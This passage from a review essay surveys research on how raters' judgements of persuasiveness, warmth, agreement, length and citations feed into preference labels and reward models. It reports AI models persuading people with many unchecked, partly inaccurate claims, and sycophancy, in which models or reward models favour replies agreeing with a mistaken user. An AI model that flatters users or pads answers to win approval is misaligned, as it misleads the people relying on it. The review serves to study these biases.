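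The follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first appeared in June 2026 and compared newer models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all were instructed to supply facts. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. On political issues, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

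Speed and length seem to explain the gap. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than coached debaters. The average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%.

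Participants hardly noticed the false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. In the two-weight model, the weight a was close to zero in these conversations, even though a fact-checker could check claims of this kind.

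Confident wording did not explain the AI systems' success. They used fewer intensifying words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these words did not reduce the systems' advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which such words accounted for part of a model's advantage over people. The new result may have little bearing on hedged answers like the one in the sleep example, because everyone in these conversations was trying to win.

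### From a changed opinion to a preference label

Persuasion experiments measure changes of opinion, which are different from preference labels. A participant hears only one side, over several turns, and reports what she now thinks about a policy. She could change her mind and still think the conversation was poor, or enjoy it and keep her original view. So a ten-point shift on an opinion scale doesn't convert into a value of c, the weight that raters put on persuasive features.

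The setting differs too. The 2025 study found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and most labelling tasks show raters something closer to the message. Raters also see a second answer, and if it contradicts the first, they may notice a problem they would have missed in a one-sided conversation. But the longer, more detailed answer may look even better next to a short, hedged one.

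These experiments show that people can come to believe things based on claims they don't check, as a rater might believe the widow's story, but not that such beliefs affect which response a rater chooses.

*AI out-persuades expert humans* also includes participants' ratings of their conversation partner, which are closer to a judgement of quality than a change of mind is. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. People therefore rated the fact-packed version's arguments more highly, as well as changing their minds. But the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it's unclear which of these people valued.

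*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's arguments for and against possible answers to questions swayed people's ratings of how plausible those answers were. The researchers chose GPT-4o after a smaller study in which people tended to find its arguments the most convincing, so a typical model's arguments might have less effect.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Raters give their labels within minutes, when the effect is strongest, and those labels stay in the training data after the raters have changed their minds back.

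A direct test would ask raters to choose the better of two answers that reach the same conclusion, one of them padded with extra claims, some false. Regressions on existing votes come closer to measuring this choice, but they lack random assignment. Tests of how reward models score hedged text show what the models learned from such choices, regardless of why raters made them.

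## Experiments on emotional tone, warmth and agreement

The widow's story contains almost no facts, but it may be the part of the answer that a tired reader remembers. Such a story can sway a rater in several ways, which research on "emotional" or "sycophantic" language often doesn't distinguish.

An emotional appeal is an argument. It implies that because the widow slept after a week on the capsules, the reader might too, and the birdsong helps the reader imagine it. Warmth is a matter of tone. "Months of bad sleep are exhausting, and I'm sorry" gives no reason to believe anything about the supplement, and a writer could add it to the hedged answer without changing any claims. Agreement means reaching the same conclusion as the user. If she had written that she was sure the supplement would work, an answer that confirmed this would agree with her, even if its prose were flat.

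Emotional tone, warmth and agreement can each occur without the others. A doctor can gently tell a patient that she is wrong, or tell her a frightening story to change her mind.

In the cleanest test of emotional appeal, raters would choose between two answers with the same facts, length and courtesy, one reporting a result as a plain figure and the other telling it as one person's story. Researchers have run three experiments that come near this, but none isolates emotional appeal, so their evidence about it is indirect. In one, the researchers told readers to judge by feeling and did not change the text. Another changed the manner of a reply but kept its verdict. The third compared a correction with a well-written falsehood that agreed with the user.

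### Telling readers to judge by feeling

*Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (Martel, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) reports four online experiments in which 3,884 people rated political headlines that had circulated on social media, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Beforehand, some read that feelings lead to good decisions and that they should rely on emotion. Others read the same advice about reason. The last three experiments also had a control group that read neither.

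The average ratings below follow from the researchers' regression on all four experiments.

| Instruction | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on emotion | 2.32 | 3.53 |
| None | 2.20 | 3.51 |
| Rely on reason | 2.23 | 3.55 |

Telling people to rely on emotion raised their belief in false headlines by 0.12 points. Measured from the bottom of the scale, belief rose from 1.20 points to 1.32, which Martel and colleagues describe as an increase of about 10%. Belief in true headlines hardly changed, so the gap between the two shrank from 1.31 points to 1.21, although the overall test of whether the instructions changed that gap fell just short of statistical significance. People still rated the false headlines as more likely false than true.

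In the two-weight model, this could be a small fall in a, the weight on accuracy, or a rise in c, the weight on persuasive features, if the false headlines were more emotional. Martel and colleagues cite studies that found more negative emotional language in fake news, but they balanced their own headlines only for political slant, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Telling people to rely on reason made no detectable difference compared with telling them nothing. Most of the control group said they had relied on reason anyway. Labelling companies may therefore change little by just asking their raters to be rational.

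There are also reasons to doubt the effect of the emotion instruction. The researchers admit that the instruction was heavy-handed, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. The researchers also replaced their preregistered analysis after recognising that it could introduce bias. The fourth experiment, with 1,175 people from a different recruitment platform, found essentially no effect. Its participants followed the instructions less closely, which may explain this.

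Raters who read the widow's story are not told to trust their feelings. The result would apply to them only if the story itself led them to do so, and the experiment did not test whether a text can have that effect.

### A kinder reply with the same verdict

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to a matched pair, though it tested warmth of manner. The researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose replies that said they were. Language models then rewrote each reply to be more receptive, a term from social psychology for language that shows a willingness to engage with another person's view. A receptive writer hedges, points out common ground, acknowledges the other person's perspective and phrases criticism constructively, but need not give up their own opinion.

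Isley and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who likes a bad poem. A receptive reply can acknowledge that the appeal is easy to see and then point out serious flaws. Replying only "I like the poem" isn't particularly warm, but it defers completely to the user's opinion.

In their experiment, 200 participants each judged five posts from a pool of 100. People had written half of the original replies, and language models had written the other half. Participants first said whether they thought the asker was in the wrong. They then saw the original reply and its rewrite side by side, in random order, and rated the quality of each from 1 to 7. They also said which reply the asker would be more likely to listen to, and which commenter they would rather consult about a problem of their own. They answered these two questions on a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely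 the rewrite). The researchers had checked by hand that both versions reached the same verdict, and the rewrites were about as long as the originals.

| Measure (positive values favour the rewrite) | Human originals | Model originals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, all participants | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| Quality, those who thought the asker was wrong | 1.66 | 0.12 |
| Asker would listen, all participants | 1.00 | 0.24 |
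| Asker would listen, those who thought the asker was wrong | 1.17 | 0.28 |
| Would consult, all participants | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Would consult, those who thought the asker was wrong | 1.09 | 0.26 |

Participants thought the asker was in the wrong about 62% of the time. In those cases they clearly preferred the kinder versions of human comments, so sympathy with the asker's side cannot explain the result. The evidence is weaker for model replies, where the kinder versions scored 0.12 points higher on quality among these participants, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.28, so the gain may be zero. These participants still expected the asker to listen more to the kinder version and would rather have consulted its author.

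The large effect for human comments partly reflects how rude Reddit can be. One comment in the wider dataset used a swear word to tell a parent to grow up. The researchers removed profanity before the experiment, but a rewrite could still improve a comment a lot just by removing the scorn. The preference for rewrites was weaker when the original was more receptive, and the models' originals were much more receptive than the human ones. Raters in RLHF usually compare two answers from language models, so the small effect for model-written text is probably the better guide to their choices. Even a small effect can matter, because training can enlarge it.

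Both replies reached the same conclusion, so this preference is not a mistake about accuracy. In the two-weight model, it is evidence for t, the part of c that comes from liking an answer's manner. The experiment did not compare a kind reply that had the wrong verdict with a blunt reply that had the right one, so it cannot show how much accuracy people would give up for kindness. Moral advice is also poorly suited to measuring that trade-off because it has no answer key. Both the top Reddit comment and a model had blamed the asker, yet participants disagreed with that verdict 27% of the time.

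The result seems to conflict with Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers gave cautious answers the lowest scores, because receptive writing includes hedges. Both findings may be right, since a hedge can be tactful, as in "I think you were a bit harsh", or suggest that the writer can't help, as in "I don't know much about sloe gin". But the rewrites combined hedging with several other changes, so they may have won despite their hedges. The rewriting models may also have made the text more fluent, as Isley and colleagues acknowledge.

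Isley and colleagues also draw a conclusion about how researchers measure sycophancy. Several widely used measures have a language model mark whether a reply validates the user, gives advice indirectly, accepts the user's framing or sounds positive. When Isley and colleagues rewrote a larger set of Reddit comments to be more receptive, 98% of the rewrites kept the original verdict, yet the rewrites scored as much more sycophantic. If a study using such measures finds that raters reward sycophancy, the raters may partly be rewarding courtesy.

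However, instructing a language model to change its manner can also make it agree more. Isley and colleagues showed models each quarrel twice, once in the asker's own words and once as a story about "Person A", and recorded which version led the model to blame the asker less. A score of 0.5 means that neither version had an overall advantage, and a higher score means that the model went easier on the asker when she told the story herself. Instructing the models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote their judgement first and then reworded it, the scores stayed close to their original levels, at 0.48 and 0.50, although the replies became much more receptive.

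If warmer answers tend to be more deferential, a rater who chooses them for their warmth will also unintentionally reward deference. Researchers who have trained models to be warm report a similar side effect.

### Agreement with a mistaken user

Agreement is easier to study on questions of fact, where researchers can tell which answer is right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions, such as that vaccines are dangerous or that the sun looks yellow from space. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment, and crowdworkers chose between a reply that agreed with the user and one that explained the error.

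A language model wrote both replies. To make the agreeable reply as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model (their term for a reward model) scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without the internet or any other way to check facts. The researchers wanted to know how well people can supervise a model on subjects outside their expertise.

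Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues counted a misconception as harder if Claude 2, a language model from 2023, rated it more likely to be true. Some of the items are open to dispute, such as the statement in the hardest group that evidence strongly suggests kindergarten is crucial for children's development. The researchers checked the items that a model had written but concede that some statements in the set may be true, in which case preferring the agreeable reply would not be an error.

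In the paper, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction included an explanation, the model scored the agreeable reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, so these percentages do not measure how often human raters would make the same mistake.

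The experiment is also weaker evidence about sycophancy among raters than its subject suggests. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeable reply flattered an imaginary user rather than them. They chose between a persuasive case for a falsehood and a case for the truth, so their choices show how well people without sources can tell the two apart. Sharma and colleagues expected labels from independent crowdworkers to be more reliable than labels from people who hold the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who label answers to their own prompts rests on the same concern.

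Sharma and colleagues mention combining more people's preferences as a possible remedy. By Condorcet's jury theorem, this would make labels more accurate on misconceptions where the typical crowdworker tends to prefer the correction, but less accurate where she tends to prefer the falsehood.

Testing whether people reward agreement with themselves requires users to judge replies about their own beliefs or conduct. Cheng and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026. According to Isley and colleagues' summary, people rated replies more favourably when the replies assigned the user less blame. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a paper on where sycophancy comes from, cites Cheng and colleagues as showing that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice, which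 creates an incentive for the behaviour to persist. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), in reviewing research on sycophancy, describes users who rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

In Cheng and colleagues' work, a reply that agrees more with the user reaches a different verdict, one that blames the user less. Isley and colleagues kept the verdict the same and still found that people preferred kinder wording. Together, the results suggest that people judging moral advice prefer both lenient verdicts and gentle wording. They don't show which preference is stronger, or that users who preferred the lenient reply got worse advice, since those users may really have been less to blame.

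Users who click the thumbs-up button or vote on Arena are rating answers to their own prompts, much like someone judging advice about her own quarrel. Paid crowdworkers rate answers to other people's prompts, so they are closer to Sharma and colleagues' participants. Arena votes also show whether certain tones win more often.

### Raters under strain

Experiments usually measure raters under one set of conditions, but the same person may choose differently after a bad week. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain draws raters towards comforting answers. In the pattern they call "survival level emotional authenticity", an answer immediately acknowledges the user's feelings, validates them unconditionally, echoes their emotional language and puts off practical advice. For the sleep question, such an answer would dwell on how lonely the nights must be before mentioning the trials or suggesting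 a doctor.

The proposed mechanism draws on two ideas from psychology. People use their own feelings as information when making judgments, so a distressed rater may take relief at reading an answer as a sign of its quality. Distress also makes people seek closeness and safety, according to attachment theory, and a validating answer may seem to offer both. The hypothesis differs from ordinary sycophancy because it doesn't require the rater to share the user's opinions.

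Any strain that affects the labels might come from another job at the same vendor, such as reviewing violent or abusive content, or from preference labelling itself, when prompts describe self-harm, abuse or bereavement. If it comes from another job, its effect should vary with a worker's past assignments, whereas strain from the labelling should shift her choices within a session as she reads more distressing prompts.

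Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer answers that validate without conditions.
- A model trained on affected labels shows the pattern most strongly when users write about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral factual questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters, under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
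- Affected models spend much more of their answers validating distressed users than steering them towards practical help.
- When a prompt falls between emotional support and a safety refusal, as when a user mentions suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards supportive engagement over a stock refusal.

Only the first of these is about raters, and testing it requires private records from the companies that employ them. The other four concern what models write, which has many possible causes, such as a company deliberately designing a warm persona. To rule some of these out, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with general training towards friendliness, which they assume would raise warmth about equally on every topic. That assumption is doubtful, because a developer could reasonably want more sympathy in answers about grief than in answers about tax, and would then produce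 the predicted pattern even with well-rested raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that the pattern alone would not show that rater strain was the cause.

The paper proposes an audit but does not test these predictions. Researchers would give a model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and measure features such as how early validation appears. A planned pilot would check the measures by applying them to three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available model. The pilot could reveal little about strained raters, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for that model's newly generated comparisons. At most, it might detect an emotional style passed on by an AI judge.

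The authors also suggest investigating the cause by comparing people's ratings under neutral conditions and under induced stress. They note that this experiment would need ethical review because it could harm participants who have been through trauma.

Research on mood and judgement offers some support for the general idea. Before their experiments on instructions, Martel and colleagues asked 409 people how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions, then had them rate the accuracy of true and false headlines. People who reported stronger emotions, whether pleasant or unpleasant, tended to find the false headlines more believable. On a four-point scale, predicted belief in false headlines was 0.5 points above the minimum for people with the least negative emotion and 1.45 points above it for those with the most. The strength of people's emotions was almost unrelated to their belief in true headlines.

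This was a correlation, and people who feel strongly may also differ from others in other ways. Martel and colleagues review earlier studies that point the other way, in which sad or negative moods made people more sceptical and better at detecting deception. A strained rater might therefore become easier to sway or harder to fool. Neither line of research tested whether such a rater would choose the more comforting of two answers.

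## Statistical analyses of votes already cast

Arena shows visitors two answers, often one cheerful and one flat, and records which one they pick. Researchers can search these records for features that winning answers share. The features were not randomly assigned, but the votes are real preference labels, which several of the experiments on confidence and evidence lacked.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

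Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to its votes. Each visitor sees answers from two anonymous models, and the fit gives every model a single strength. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, put the style of the two answers into the same equation:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + g × style difference))

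Here s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the models that wrote the answers, and g is the coefficient of a style feature such as length. The program chooses the strengths and g together to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If longer answers win more often than the strengths of their models predict, g for length is positive.

Li and colleagues divide the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, because twenty extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. They then normalise the result so that the coefficients of different features are comparable. In regressions like this one, that usually means dividing by the standard deviation, so one unit would be a typical gap between two answers, which may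 be several citations or a hundred words.

A later study found a coefficient of 0.209 for the number of citations. When two models are equally strong, the same formula gives the answer with one more unit of citations a 1/(1 + e^−0.209), or about 55%, chance of winning. If its model would otherwise win 70% of the time, the extra unit raises this to 74%.

The coefficient g resembles c, the weight that raters put on persuasive features, but this equation has no term for accuracy. Including each model's strength adjusts for the average quality of its answers, but not for a model doing unusually well on one question. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, with a equal to 1, and an answer one unit longer is on average 0.3 units more accurate. The regression would give length a coefficient of about 0.3, although c is zero. Li and colleagues mention one such case, in which working through a reasoning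 problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

They measured length and three kinds of formatting (headings, bold text and lists), and found that length mattered far more than formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjusted ranking treats length as pure style, so if some of the longer answers deserved to win, it underrates the models that wrote them.

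### Cheerful and neutral answers

Arena extended the method to tone in 2025. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five classes, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject was happy or sad. "Very positive" answers were extremely enthusiastic, cheerful or encouraging, and "positive" answers were friendly and supportive. "Neutral" answers were calm and factual, with minimal emotion. "Negative" included slightly dismissive or frustrated answers, and "very negative" included angry or sarcastic ones. The regression also included the number of emojis.

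Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative, and even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena suspects that very negative answers did well because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and then vote for the answer that does. Those votes are not a sign of bias, because the visitors asked for that tone.

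These win rates also reflect which models use which tone. If one strong model wrote cheerfully and several weaker ones wrote flatly, cheerful answers would win most of their comparisons even if no visitor cared about tone. The regression handles this better because it includes each model's strength, and a positive tone still had a strong positive effect. Arena ran the regression again without the formatting features and got the same result. This second run is a weak check because, without those features, the regression can attribute to tone the effect of any bold headings that tend to come with it.

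When the regression adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting together, xAI's Grok-3 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in rank, and Anthropic's plainer Claude 3.7 rose noticeably. Part of the first two models' advantage was therefore associated with their style. It is unclear how much tone alone contributed to these changes, and the ranks do not show whether either company trained its model to be cheerful in order to win votes.

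The five classes also don't separate emotional appeal, warmth and agreement. "Highly encouraging" could describe a reply that is kind to a worried user, or one that calls her bad plan brilliant. A sad story told calmly might count as neutral. Refusals can easily read as dismissive, and if the classifier put them among the negative answers, part of the 78% would reflect visitors' dislike of getting no help, which also lowered scores most among Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers.

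The win rates combine all kinds of prompts, so 64% is a poor estimate of how often the widow's story would beat the hedged answer about the supplement. Visitors have good reason to prefer enthusiasm in a birthday poem but may not in an answer about a medicine. Arena acknowledges that the cheerful answers may simply have been better.

### What people say they value and what they reward

A rater who picks the cheerful answer may say she found it more helpful. With PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, researchers can compare what people say they value with the answers they score highly. Its participants, crowdworkers from many countries, first rated how important various qualities of an AI model were to them on a scale from 0 to 100. Being factual and informative averaged 89, and being helpful and relevant averaged 90. Each participant then held up to seven conversations, in which up to four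 models answered the same opening message and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these scores from 1,396 people. They used simple programs to measure twelve features of each answer. Seven were meant to match qualities from the survey. For example, they used the density of numbers and names to measure factual content. The survey had not asked about the other five: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI".

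An answer one standard deviation longer than the other answers to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher, after adjustment for the other features, the model and the position on the screen. This was the strongest association, followed by relevance to the prompt at 3.7 points. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.9 points higher, and refusal language with scores 2.1 points lower. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference.

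Later in each conversation, participants scored two answers from the same model. Greater length was again associated with higher scores, by 1.8 points. Differences between models cannot explain this result, but differences in quality could, because the same model may write a fuller and better answer on one attempt than on the next.

Participants also judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names had almost no relation to that judgment. Since nobody checked the answers, this result has two possible explanations. Participants may have taken length as a sign of accuracy, as the theory predicts for raters who cannot check. Or they may have been responding to the word "informative" in the survey, because longer answers often are more informative.

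Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. When they measured qualities with the text features, people who cared about a quality one standard deviation more, relative to their other priorities, put an average of 0.09 points more weight on the matching feature, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they instead used how factual, safe or creative other participants had found each model, the average increase was 0.93 points, clearly different from zero.

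People therefore seem to reward responses that they perceive as having the qualities they say they value. This is only partly reassuring for anyone training a model on their scores, because length may make a response seem factual.

Asking raters for their reasons may not expose such a bias. After each conversation, participants rated how much each quality had mattered in their choice. These ratings closely matched their impressions of the chosen answer but were only very weakly associated with its length, and Chen and colleagues detected no association with its positive sentiment or its praise of the user. Specific complaints were more informative, as participants who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback on earlier conversations gave length less weight when they scored later ones.

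Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, looked at tone in the same dataset. They used Perspective, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a comment shows qualities such as compassion or toxicity. An answer whose combined estimate for reasoning and nuance was ten percentage points higher scored about 13% higher. Ten points more compassion went with a score only about 2% higher. (These figures come from converting the regression coefficients directly. The paper prints 24% for reasoning, because it takes a tenth of the effect of a full-range change, and that shortcut overstates large positive effects.)

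Personal storytelling lowered scores by about 6% for every ten points. Perspective defines it as using a personal experience or story to support a statement, much as the answer with the widow does. This result is the closest any of these analyses comes to measuring how an anecdote affects ratings, and it is evidence against the idea that anecdotes win. But a story about a widow differs somewhat from a chatbot describing its own experiences, which may have seemed odd. Perspective's makers also designed it for comments by people.

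Kyrychenko and colleagues' findings seem to contradict the Arena analysis, in which neutral answers did badly. But the two analyses measured different things, since an answer can be cheerful without being compassionate and closely reasoned without being flat. Their conversations also differed in subject. About 60% of PRISM's were on the participant's values or a controversial topic, which probably favours careful reasoning, whereas Arena's visitors ask for whatever they like. Kyrychenko and colleagues also did not control for length in their regressions. Nuanced answers tend to be long, so some of the apparent preference for nuance may be a preference for length.

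They also found that toxic answers had lower scores on average but were more likely to come top in conversations about controversial topics, perhaps because a few people liked them a great deal. A model trained only on which answer came top could therefore learn to reward an answer that most people dislike.

### Links that support a claim and links that do not

For citations, the main source of votes is a version of Arena in which both models search the web. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025 from visitors who asked their own questions and could click the links in each answer. They fitted these votes with Li and colleagues' method. Length had a coefficient of 0.334, which gives the longer answer about a 58% chance of winning when the two differ by one unit. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, which corresponds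 to a chance of about 55%.

To test whether the quality of the links mattered, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations and used an AI model to split each answer into claims paired with their links. A program fetched the linked pages, and the model judged whether each page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim. Human experts validated a subset of these judgments. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, or 57% for each after rounding. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

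Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. This fits Ding and colleagues' experiment, in which even random links may have raised trust slightly, but the coefficients for the two kinds of citation may differ more than the estimates suggest. With 800 votes, each would have a standard error of at least 0.07 if one unit is one standard deviation, so users could favour supporting citations by a fair margin without the analysis detecting it. Longer answers also tend to have more citations of both kinds, so both coefficients may include some of the effect of length.

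Many of the irrelevant links were also hard to spot. Some led to a page on a related subject, and others followed claims that differed only slightly from what the page reported. A visitor would have had to read the page closely to notice. She might reject a link to something absurd and still accept most of these.

One comparison suggests that the preference for citations is partly justified. Miroyan and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on Arena's ordinary text site, and hid the links. Visitors had no overall preference, but on factual lookups they favoured the version that had searched. The appearance of the links cannot explain this. Searching probably gave the answers better information, and better-informed answers will often have more citations too.

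The preference for length varied with the type of question. On factual lookups its coefficient was 0.156, less than half the overall figure. The preference for citations was strongest when visitors asked for an analysis, and not significant when they asked for practical guidance. The two-weight model would predict the result for length if a simple fact is easier to check than an analysis. But the result may equally arise because a question about a date needs only a short answer.

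Visitors also preferred answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers and suggest that Wikipedia was often too broad for the question or too slow to cover recent events. If that is right, visitors were judging how well a source suited their question, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only count links.

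### Researchers as raters

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Its main raters were 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed papers and an hour of training. For each question, two models received the same passages from published papers and wrote plain-text answers with citations. When a second expert from a closely related field judged the same pairs of answers, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. By January 2026 the site had 20,832 votes.

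These voters were much less impressed by irrelevant citations. Each percentage in the table is the chance that an answer one unit ahead wins when the models are equally strong.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), together with contradicting ones |
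| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |

The coefficients in the row for irrelevant citations are not directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category, so the negative coefficient may come mostly from contradictions. The units may also differ. SciArena's models all worked from the same passages, so their citation counts could vary less. If one unit is one standard deviation, it would then represent fewer extra citations on SciArena than on Search Arena, and SciArena's coefficient would be smaller even if both groups valued each citation equally.

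In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons and found that more citations made an answer less likely to win. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as entropy. Ten citations have an entropy of 3.3 bits if each is to a different paper, but only 0.5 bits if nine are to the same paper. Their regression also accounted for length, the age of the cited papers, the share of an answer's content that the other answer lacked, and differences between models, subjects and types of question.

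A one-standard-deviation advantage in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. The same advantage in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Unique content raised it by 4.2 points, and length had no significant effect.

Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient for citation count, and Hou and colleagues found a negative one. Both can be right, because the coefficients probably measure different effects. An answer with more citations usually draws on more papers and has more to report, and a coefficient that does not hold papers and content fixed includes their benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that one extra unit of citations brings 0.6 units of diversity and 0.6 units of unique content with it. The total effect is then −3.5 + 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 4.2, or about +0.1 points. Hou and colleagues' figure measures the effect of adding citations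 without adding papers or content, which mostly means citing the same papers again, and researchers may find that tiresome.

The same reasoning applies to length, which had a positive coefficient in Zhao and colleagues' analysis and a negligible one in Hou and colleagues'. Researchers may have preferred longer answers for their content. Differences in the data could also contribute, since Hou and colleagues used a smaller set of votes, covering 23 models, and dropped ties and answers without citations.

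Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, where 31 annotators with PhD-level training had judged the answers. Diversity again raised an answer's chance of winning (by 11.7 points), and the number of citations again lowered it (by 6.5). Annotators also penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. Length, which had made no difference before, now raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points. But all 169 pairs compared the same two models, and the regression had no term for which model wrote which answer. If one model wrote both longer and better answers, the estimated effect of length would include the effect of quality.

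### AI judges given the same pairs

Hou and colleagues also gave the pairs to four AI judges: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork. Skywork's developer had trained it specifically to compare answers. The judges saw only the text and could not open the sources. All four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers had on SciArena, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Skywork marked down answers with more citations by 12.8 points, while Gemma and Qwen showed no significant preference about the number of citations. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, but Skywork hardly did.

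Hou and colleagues then ran an experiment on the judges, damaging the reference list of one randomly chosen answer from each ResearchQA pair and leaving its text unchanged. Giving the references wrong years or scrambling the words in their titles reduced the judges' chance of choosing the answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping web addresses among the references, so that links no longer led to the papers named, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the judges.

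A reader who clicked the links would notice the swapped addresses at once, but the judges reacted far more to how the references looked on the page. Their reactions were not entirely sensible, since wrong past years hurt an answer more than impossible future ones.

### Expertise, sources and the type of question

Expertise is only one possible explanation for the contrast between the two citation sites. Researchers may be better than the public at spotting empty citations, because they can recognise a paper from its authors and year and know without opening it that it has nothing to do with the claim. But the sites also differed in other ways. SciArena's raters were trained and were voting for a research project, while Search Arena's visitors had no obligation to vote carefully. SciArena's answers cited scientific papers, while Search Arena's cited anything on the web, from news reports to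 TikTok. SciArena's questions were about research, where people often ask mainly to get a well-supported claim, while Search Arena's included requests for shopping advice and poems.

Both groups could look up the sources an answer cited, so access to sources is not a clear difference between them either. None of the three analyses reports how often raters looked up sources. The researchers may have done better because they read more of the sources or because they needed to read fewer.

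Separating these explanations would take an experiment. Researchers and ordinary visitors would judge the same pairs of answers, and half of each group would have no working links. If expertise were the explanation, the researchers without links would still reject irrelevant citations. The experimenter would also have to add the irrelevant citations to otherwise identical answers, because citations that a model chose may come with other faults. Li and colleagues wrote of running randomised trials for length and formatting, and Miroyan and colleagues call for controlled work on causes.

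Until someone runs such trials, a positive coefficient for length, cheerfulness or links may mean either that the feature swayed raters or that they were right to prefer the answers that had it. Hou and colleagues point out that an AI judge can learn to rely on a feature even if it does not cause people's preferences. A reward model may likewise learn to reward length even if the longer answers won because they were more accurate.

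## What reward models learn from the labels, and corrections after labelling

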